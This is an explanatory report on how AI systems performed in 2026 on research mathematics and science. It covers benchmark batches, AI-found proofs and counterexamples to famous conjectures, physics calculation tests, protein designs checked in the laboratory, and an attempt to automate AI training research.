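Problem 3 concerns independent coin tosses, each with probability p of landing heads. The coins have non-negative weights that add up to 1. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. With three equal weights, this fails for every p between 1/3 and 1/2. One head weighs only 1/3, so at least two coins must land heads, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is less than p throughout that range; at p = 0.4, for example, it is 35.2%. With two equal weights, it fails for every p between 1/2 and 1, because both coins must land heads and p² is less than p.

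The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but they proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main idea was to connect the question with an old conjecture about sums of real numbers, on which other mathematicians had made partial progress. ProofCouncil did not find this connection, but it proved the inequality when p is 1/k for a whole number k, and then, with a pairing argument that appeared to be new, when p is 2/k for k of at least 6. All three referees considered the mathematics correct and novel, and recommended minor revisions. Neither solution answers the question for every p, so a valuable partial result was enough to pass on this problem.

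ChatGPT and UCLA's harness attempted more and failed. Both relied on the same two supporting claims, neither of which appeared in the sources they cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to UCLA's version of one claim. Both systems ran on GPT-5.5 Pro, so their agreement was poor evidence that the claims were true.

### A different proof for the heat equation

The clearest case of a method unlike the human one is Problem 5, from Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti. Imagine a string pinned at height zero at both ends, with height u(x, t) at position x and time t. Its height changes according to

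∂u/∂t = ½ ∂²u/∂x² + δ₀(u) + noise.

The first term on the right smooths the string, the way heat spreading along a rod evens out its temperature. The noise disturbs every point at every moment. The middle term pushes the string upwards with infinite strength, but only where its height is exactly zero.

An invariant probability measure is a probability distribution over shapes of the string that the equation leaves unchanged. If the starting shape is drawn at random from that distribution, the shape at every later time has the same distribution. Contestants had to prove or disprove that there is at most one. (The answer is that there is.)

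Without the push, the equation is well understood and has a Gaussian (bell-curve) invariant measure. Girsanov's theorem, a classical way to add a push, treats it as a change in the probabilities of the noise. Under suitable conditions, anything that had probability zero without the push still has probability zero with it. But the theorem needs a reasonably well-behaved push, and this one is so concentrated that it is not an ordinary function. The contributors listed Girsanov's theorem among the classical methods that appear to fail for this push, and used asymptotic methods instead, which compare solutions with different starting shapes only in the long run.

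ProofCouncil made the classical approach work. It first bounded the accumulated effect of the push over time using the stochastic sewing lemma. This lemma, due to Khoa Lê, assembles a random quantity from its approximate contributions over many short intervals. The bound implied that the push was a small enough disturbance for Girsanov's theorem to apply. Therefore, at any positive time, a set of shapes that has probability zero under the Gaussian measure also has probability zero for the string with the push. Uniqueness followed by a standard argument. The contributors also used estimates from a sewing lemma, but in a different way. ProofCouncil's intermediate result is somewhat stronger than theirs because it holds at a finite time and not only in the limit.

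All three referees judged the AI proof essentially flawless. It cost $313 in model calls, while the human proof took a team with two kinds of expertise four to five weeks. The AI proof used only existing tools, but it used one of them to make another work that specialists in the field had expected to fail. Mathematicians would ordinarily credit a colleague who saw this connection with having had an idea.

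### The October batch and the penalty for wrong proofs

The third batch allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages, and five systems were tested on it between 2 and 5 October. ProofCouncil returned, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models, and solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists three other systems: MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved four; Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, solved three; and Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

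OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil have both improved and become cheaper since June, when they cost $117 and about $3,200 respectively. ProofCouncil still cost $1,852 more than Astra's single attempts and solved two more problems, which is about $926 per additional problem. A harness can also do worse than one of the models it uses, as MerLean did.

Every solution from Humanize contained major errors, although the run cost about $2,000. The reviewers considered Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general tests. But Humanize was the only open-weight entrant, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from its model, Kimi K3, and how much from the harness.

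The reviewers scored exposition and attribution separately this time. They found the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. First Proof describes this as a substantial improvement over June. The writing remained weak, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes correctness scores that ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct and a blank earning zero. Suppose that every right proof scores 1 and every wrong one −1. If a proof is right with probability p, the expected score from submitting it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is better than leaving a blank only if the proof is more likely right than wrong, so a system needs some idea of which of its proofs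 are good to decide when to submit.

Siege was the system that withheld answers, submitting nothing on Problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. This spared the referees up to five wrong proofs and protected its score, but it did not make the remaining proofs unusually trustworthy. Three of its five submissions (60%) were correct, compared with 70% of Astra's, and Astra answered every problem. Five submissions are too few to put much weight on that difference, but they suggest that Siege's internal checks still let through proofs that the referees would not accept.

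### How much ten problems can settle

If the ten problems were a random draw from a large pool, a score of seven would be compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 93%, and a score of nine with about 55% to nearly 100%. The October gap between ProofCouncil and Astra is therefore weak evidence by itself. When two equally good systems differ on exactly two problems, the same system solves both half the time. ProofCouncil's lead over the bare model in June adds a little evidence in its favor. The gap between Astra and Humanize is much harder to attribute to chance. If two equally good systems differed on seven problems, the same system would solve all seven less than 2% of the time.

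The rise from five to seven for OpenAI's models is also uncertain, because the two batches contained different problems, graded under different rules. In October, human proofs could be longer and a wrong answer carried a penalty. Reusing the same problems would allow a cleaner comparison, but First Proof publishes the solutions after each batch. In September, Jiang and colleagues ran a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems with web access turned off, and counted ten passes out of ten. Turning off web access does not remove what a model learned in training, and a language model, not referees, graded the answers. One of the ten passes was again a partial answer to the coin problem.

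Ten correct solutions can still show that a capability exists. One flawless proof of an unpublished theorem, produced without human help and by a different method from the one its discoverers used, is enough to refute the claim that these systems can only reproduce proofs they have read.

Results on First Proof don't show how often a mathematician could expect such help, because each of its problems has a precise statement and a known proof of limited length, which a person doing research usually can't count on. Schmitt and colleagues also collected 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, and sent them ProofCouncil's attempts. The researchers responded to 21 of the attempts and judged five to be complete solutions and two more to be promising. Eight others contained useful partial progress, four contained no errors but little progress, and two solved an easier problem than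 the intended one. ProofCouncil's rate of confirmed complete solutions was about 24% of the attempts that drew a response, compared with 60% on the June problems, although the system changed somewhat between runs. The drop is far larger on problems selected for their difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in October, but only two of the 68 open Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it.

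## Open mathematical problems solved by AI, and how often attempts fail

Solving an open problem is stronger evidence of novelty than answering a First Proof question, whose contributor already has an answer. A model that settles an open problem has produced an argument nobody had written down, apart from the occasional solution overlooked in an old paper. In two cases from 2026, the model's answer was the opposite of what most mathematicians had expected.

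A list of solved problems is weak evidence of reliability because it leaves out the failed attempts. In April 2026, Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*) that AI was achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The successes have since become far more impressive, but most of the failures are still unreported.

### The unit distance conjecture

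In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie in a plane. On a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance one, which gives nearly 2n pairs. A finer grid gives more pairs. With spacing 1/5, two points are one unit apart if they are separated by five steps along an axis, or by three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Each point then has twelve neighbours at distance one, which gives about 6n pairs. With spacing 1/√1105, each point has 32 such neighbours, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in several ways.

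As n grows, finer grids give each point more neighbours, but this number grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, even n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. Refuting this required showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs of neighbours.

An unreleased OpenAI model found such arrangements in May 2026. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* describes them as less symmetric than a grid and based on advanced number theory. The points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are the complex numbers a + bi with whole numbers a and b. The model replaced these with the integers of larger and larger number systems and projected a selection of them onto the plane. In a suitable sequence of systems, the number of points and the number of neighbours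 at distance one both grow exponentially with the size of the system. The number of neighbours is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points, as the refutation requires. Number theorists had studied such systems for decades, but applying them to a question about distances between points was new.

That step was not obvious to specialists. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. A colleague credited AI models with "original ingenious ideas". Bloom has criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, because many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. But Adamczewski and Bloom exempt the unit distance conjecture and two others, which many papers had addressed, from this criticism and call their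 solution a watershed.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that send each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the map, so no two points, however far apart, land in the same place.

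On 19 July 2026 Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point (P, Q, R), where

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Differentiating the three formulas shows that the determinant is −2 at every point. This takes a page or two by hand and an instant with a computer algebra program. Yet two different points have the same image. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term that contains x or y vanishes. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then

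P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Q = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample there too. This example does not settle the two-dimensional case.

Readers can accept this result without relying on a referee or trusting Anthropic. But they can't tell from the formulas whether Claude found them through an insight into the structure of such maps or a long search through candidates. Either way, Claude found a counterexample after mathematicians had failed to find one for 87 years. They may have failed partly because they expected the statement to be true, and people tend to put less effort into refuting what they believe.

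### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to almost every complex number s. The points where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros lie in the vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

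Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The mathematician Christina Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) describes a four-page announcement with 17 million lines of Lean. Few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis, and computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros, but such checking could not have proved it for all of them.

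Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about the difficulty of computing polynomials. The problem's central example compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas have n! terms for an n-by-n table. The minus signs let most of the determinant's terms cancel, so a computer can find it in about n³ steps. The new theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. Both proofs come with Lean versions, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

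With Claude's help, Pagel used Wikipedia's page on unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. She found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none solved with AI. For 2026 she counts thirteen, all solved with AI, although Wikipedia had not yet listed three of them. Her count is rough because it depends on which problems Wikipedia's editors consider famous, but the change is too large for that to explain.

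### Tao's objections

Tao raised several objections to evidence of this kind in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM), the field's main conference. He said that most of the public evidence had not come from controlled conditions, and he again pointed to the unreported failures. He did not deny that AI can do research mathematics. He asked the audience to assume that it soon would, and spent most of the lecture on what should follow.

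In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company reported how much these solutions cost, but not how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

Tao notes that costs and human help often go unreported too. Pagel writes that in work such as Alpöge's, a mathematician frames the question and steers while many AI agents try, compare and abandon approaches. The resulting proof is poor evidence of what the model would have done alone, though it is no less correct. The last variable on Tao's list is how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies seldom test different models on the same problems, so nobody can tell from the announcements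 when the ability first appeared or which model is strongest.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and this time it also disclosed how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its internal model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover about 9% of them.

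OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results (about 234) as full solutions and reported special cases for another 27%. The model fully solved just under 6% of the problems it attempted. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the results. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for objects that a program could test.

By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which together affect about 5% of the 372 problems. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for frontier research. The true share may well be higher, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the papers. About 156 of the results (42%) had complete Lean certificates, which make an undetected gap much less likely. OpenAI promised to add further formal proofs as it obtained them,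 but at the end of November Pagel still put the share with Lean proofs at just under half.

The best-known result in the release is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis: the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none in the critical strip with real part below 1/8. Earlier proofs had ruled out zeros only in a narrow region at the edge of the strip. The new theorem implies that the usual estimate for the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. Alpöge's proof has since superseded this result for the zeta function, but OpenAI's theorem also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The theorem's formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the Lean library's definition of the zeta function, so readers can easily check that it matches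 the intended claim.

Some of the other results depend on one another. One paper in the release argues that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients (such as y² = x³ − 2), whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The usual plan for extending that theorem was to find a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody had found one. OpenAI's model found an argument that doesn't need such a formula. The 62-page argument relies on two other new theorems from the same release, so an error in either would undermine it too.

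OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to a single agent. The theorem about the zeta function was an exception to this standard procedure. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

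The three-hour average covers only the results that OpenAI published. The model attempted nearly eleven problems for each published result, so if failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, it spent about 32 hours per published result. If it stopped early on the failures, the true figure is lower.

A success rate of 6% or 9% is low, but these were open problems, and no mathematician could settle 234 of them across most areas of the subject. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an essay by djbinder (2026), calls frontier systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, which is consistent with their failing on more than nine in ten. For a mathematician trying to solve one particular problem, the failure rate matters more than the comparison with other people.

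### FrontierMath Erdős

OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems and ran its own model on them. Adamczewski and Bloom's test, FrontierMath Erdős, addresses most of Tao's objections because every model works alone with the same software and budget, and the results cover every attempt. Bloom picked the 68 problems from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, choosing only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He roughly estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

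Within the $300 budget, each model had up to 72 hours per problem, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 papers. To score, it had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. In September, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by solving the two problems already mentioned, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 all scored zero. An accounting error had given Astra nearly twice the intended budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count a third solution, which had cost $405. Astra's other 65 attempts failed even with the extra money.

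Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but a later formal version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

Adamczewski and Bloom also let Astra try again, often with a larger budget. It solved five problems at least once.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
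|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring graphs that are nearly bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums of two numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: the Erdős–Sós conjecture | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates in graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's results depended far more on the problem than on luck. It solved two problems every time it tried, and failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. The chance of success appears to be close to zero for most problems at this budget and close to one for a few, so the 3% score does not describe a typical problem on the list. Repeated attempts helped with the three problems that Astra solved only some of the time, but the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, an average of more than $44,000 each.

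People and other AI systems have since solved more of the list. According to the benchmark's record, which Epoch AI last updated on 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved since August. At least twelve of these solutions came from outside the benchmark's own attempts, many of them from OpenAI's October release. Bloom fixed the list in advance, so nobody could have padded it with problems that AI had already solved. The share solved, a quarter of a demanding list in about two months, is therefore a much better measure of progress than a collection of announcements. It still isn't a success rate, since outsiders did not report how many attempts they made. It also shouldn't be compared with Astra's 3%, which came from one attempt at a fixed price.

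### Recombined methods and new ideas

Adamczewski and Bloom place AI solutions on a range from copies of a published solution to new combinations of known results. Erdős problem 1 shows why it takes time to place a solution on that range. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member of such a set of n numbers can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before 2026 the best construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes, using sets built from a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero. The tools come from linear algebra, which every mathematics student learns, yet the conjecture had stood for 95 years. Astra's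 two disproofs appear to be essentially the same, but its six disproofs of problem 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also seem to contain three.

Several mathematicians recognised techniques they knew in parts of the October release where they had not expected them. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) published comments from the field two days later. One contributor, Roman Sauer, has a trick of replacing a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended in a second paper. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible, and he called both solutions "deeply creative".

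Sauer's comment is good evidence that the model recombines human ideas and that recombination can impress the person who had the original idea. But the comment was a first reaction, and he may revise it after closer study.

Opinions on the zeta function theorem are harder to reconcile. Its paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after a series of exclusions, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues quote an early comment that rated its originality as "nothing much". They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the theorem an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both judgements can be right, because the first is about the methods and Calegari's is about what they achieved.

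In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. He is very unlikely to have studied 372 solutions in three days, so his claim is better read as an expectation than as a finding. Tsimerman's failed attempt, Sauer's trick and the disproof of problem 1 give much firmer support to the narrower claim that the models find combinations specialists had missed, but none of these cases shows a model creating a large new theory.

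In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao attributes AI's success to the mature theories and textbooks that people have built. Human mathematicians rely on the same theories, so using them does not make the models' solutions unoriginal. Tao's explanation does suggest that models may do worse in areas with little existing theory.

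These results also start from questions that people asked. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is much harder in his own work than proving it. A model that completes a long proof must find such statements along the way, so it has some of this skill. Solving problems from a list does not test the further skill of choosing which questions are worth asking.

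### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, since solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

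Tao, who was among them, had explained the reasoning in his lecture. In the past, a person who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, taught it to students and explained it to colleagues, so mathematicians could use the number of solutions as a measure of all these benefits. He invoked Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target. AI can produce a solution without the other benefits. Tao thinks that after a proof is found, somebody should verify it, explain it clearly, persuade other mathematicians to absorb it and finally work it into the textbooks. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can do least to speed up.

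The Riemann hypothesis shows that a problem can now be solved well before people understand the solution. No human has read the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge estimates that a human-readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. Pagel expects the proof to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody yet knows where or what they are.

The medallists' argument does not make the proofs weaker evidence of reasoning, because a proof can be correct and new before anyone understands it. But it does weaken the common assumption that solving a problem produces an idea others can use. Aaronson thinks the ideas in the October papers would lead to many further results once mathematicians understood them, and gives this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field. He is less sympathetic to critics who objected that mathematicians had never asked OpenAI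 for the work.

Some mathematicians have begun to act on the same concern. Students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a "Mathathon" in which teams would use AI to work on open problems, and several thousand people signed a letter against it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the two sides agreed to look instead for new proofs of old results whose proofs are long and hard to follow, including one of more than 250 pages. Bloom has done similar work on Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1. While trying to understand the disproof, he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in space, and found this a more natural way to see why it works.

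## Calculations, predictions and research projects in the sciences

Mathematicians can settle whether a proof is correct by examining it, but in the sciences this works only for some questions. A physicist can check the solution of a known equation on paper or by computer, but a biologist has to make a newly designed protein and test it to find out whether it sticks to its target. Research also depends on decisions that can't be checked against a known answer, such as which idea to try first, how much evidence is enough and when to abandon an approach. The best models of late 2026 rarely fail at well-defined calculations. The evidence on whole research projects is much less favourable, and most of it comes from AI research itself.

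### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 50 unpublished problems about subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Contributors usually took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The results are therefore new in a strict sense, but known methods are enough to reach them.

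Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers so that a program could grade them. The systems could write and run their own code, and each attempted the whole set once with web access and once without. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 50.

| System | With web access | Without web access | Cost with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
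| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

Astra answered 49 problems correctly, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. If the problems were drawn at random from a large pool, this score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 89% to nearly 100%.

At first, Chandra and colleagues marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the contributing experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and once these were corrected, Astra's answers proved right. Contamination does not easily explain this, because a model that had only seen the expected answers would have repeated the errors. The re-examination started from disagreements, so it could have missed a problem on which Astra and the expert made the same mistake, though two independent mistakes seldom lead to the same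 long number.

Astra failed only one problem, which no other system solved either. The task was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, using at most five terms, round coefficients and no derivative above the first. The contributor's solution uses derivatives of order 1/5 and 1/3, a specialised extension of ordinary calculus, and a term that depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem might seem unfair because it stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation". They kept it because physicists sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions to explain their data.

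Without web access, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible. Still, 46 correct answers is remarkable, because many of the problems rely on formulas that appear in specialist papers but not in the prompt. The leading models have evidently memorised much of the physics literature, which gives them the methods but not the answers. Chandra and colleagues can't entirely rule out that some answers leaked too, because some contributors used AI tools while working on their problems.

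### A game with three holes

One of the problems is a game that needs no physics. Two players hide in different holes out of three, and neither knows which of the other two the opponent is in. They take turns ordering an air strike on any hole, and both know where every strike lands. A player who hits the opponent wins, and a strike on a player's own hole does no damage. The task is to find each player's best strategy and chance of winning.

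The solution depends on firing at one's own hole, though this seems pointless. Suppose player 1 fires only at the other two holes. The first strike wins half the time. If it misses, player 2 knows player 1 would not have fired at their own hole, so player 1 must be in the third hole, and player 2 wins on the next turn. Each player therefore has a 1/2 chance of winning.

Player 1 does better by firing at any of the three holes, including their own, with equal probability. The first strike then wins only a third of the time, but otherwise player 2 can't tell whether player 1 is in the hole that was hit or in the remaining one. The two cases are equally likely, so player 2 guesses right half the time and wins a third of all games. If player 2 guesses wrong, player 1 assumes that player 2 did not fire at their own hole, works out where player 2 is and wins. Player 2 could try the same bluff,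 but it would also succeed in only a third of games.

Player 1 can therefore guarantee a 2/3 chance of winning. Player 2 can prevent anything higher by firing at the hole just hit a third of the time and at the remaining hole two thirds of the time. All five systems solved this problem, with and without web access.

Most of the other problems demand far more background. In one, the solver must find the Page time of a particular black hole, which is roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. The closest published calculation is for a five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem is set in four dimensions. A physicist who had co-written the paper with that calculation needed about a day to adapt the equations and solve them numerically. With web access, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. An expert would notice this mistake quickly, but a user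 who saw only the final number probably would not.

### Other physics tests

The leading models no longer do much better than far cheaper ones on university-level problems. On the test set of *Physics* (2025), whose updated results include models from autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.2%. The gap was larger on Chandra and colleagues' research calculations, where Astra solved 49 problems and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27.

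*PHYRD* (October 2026) tests whether models can reproduce and extend research in theoretical physics. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation before Astra, earned full marks on 22 of 29 tasks in the category "Discover". It earned two out of six points on one particle physics task.

Low scores on such tests may be misleading because the tests contain errors. Chandra and colleagues consider their problems more advanced on average than those in existing sets such as CritPt, an earlier collection of research-level physics problems, yet models scored higher on their problems than on some of those sets. Chandra and colleagues cite a September paper by Ansari and colleagues, in which experts regraded answers to leading physics tests. Ansari and colleagues reported broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

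### Choosing the question and the experiment

Before doing a calculation with a definite answer, a physicist has to choose a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into something that can be calculated. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, AI agents (models equipped with tools) are not good at replacing a question that proves too hard with an easier one that is still interesting, and when asked for new problems, they focus on details that people may find dull. Chandra and colleagues did not measure either weakness, and they acknowledge that others may have had different experiences.

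People and models can divide this work. The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes four physicists, one of whom worked for OpenAI, who were stuck on a problem they had chosen. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a smaller test in which an agent chooses experiments to measure how an unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent starts with the result of one heating experiment and a computer simulation of the material, and may design four more. It must report its estimates with margins of error and predict a measurement that it isn't allowed to make. Without telling the agent, the test designers sometimes leave real physics out of the simulation,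 such as heat escaping through the sides of the sample. An agent that trusts the simulation will then fit the wrong model to the data.

When the supplied tool was missing physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning settings. The strongest models can therefore detect that a tool is wrong, at least when the rest of the task is well defined.

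### Protein designs checked in the laboratory

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised AI models for this work. The first laboratory test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* was of small proteins designed to bind to a chosen target. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a three-dimensional shape, and to bind, it must fit part of the target's surface and attract it chemically. For one target, a receptor involved in the immune system, the model first proposed how the new protein and the receptor might interact. It then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support those interactions.

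GPT-6.2 designed protein shapes for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 proteins bound (10.9%), including at least one for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't give an exact ranking, and the 10.9% reflects the work of both GPT-6.2 and the specialised models.

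A mathematician would have little use for 322 proofs if 287 were wrong, because finding the correct ones would take so long. Here, laboratory tests identify the designs that bind. If every design had the same independent 10.9% chance of binding, testing about 26 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. To become a drug, a design that binds must also be safe and have the right effect in the body.

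A second round started from proteins that already worked. GPT-6 models rewrote the parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies) that attach to the target, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound their targets. These rates are higher partly because varying a working protein is easier than inventing one.

OpenAI also reported a computer-scored test in which designs had to contain a given structural feature. Of the designs from its newest internal model, 43.7% met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. Laboratory tests still need to confirm the internal model's lead.

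### Inventing a training method

AI research is a convenient test of whether models can do research, because an agent can run the experiments itself on computers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test from Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a method human researchers published in 2026, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, which cost thousands of dollars.

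On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO gives, but it also made training much slower. Allowing both methods about the same time, and counting only the part of Sol's method that the task permitted, reduced the figure to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

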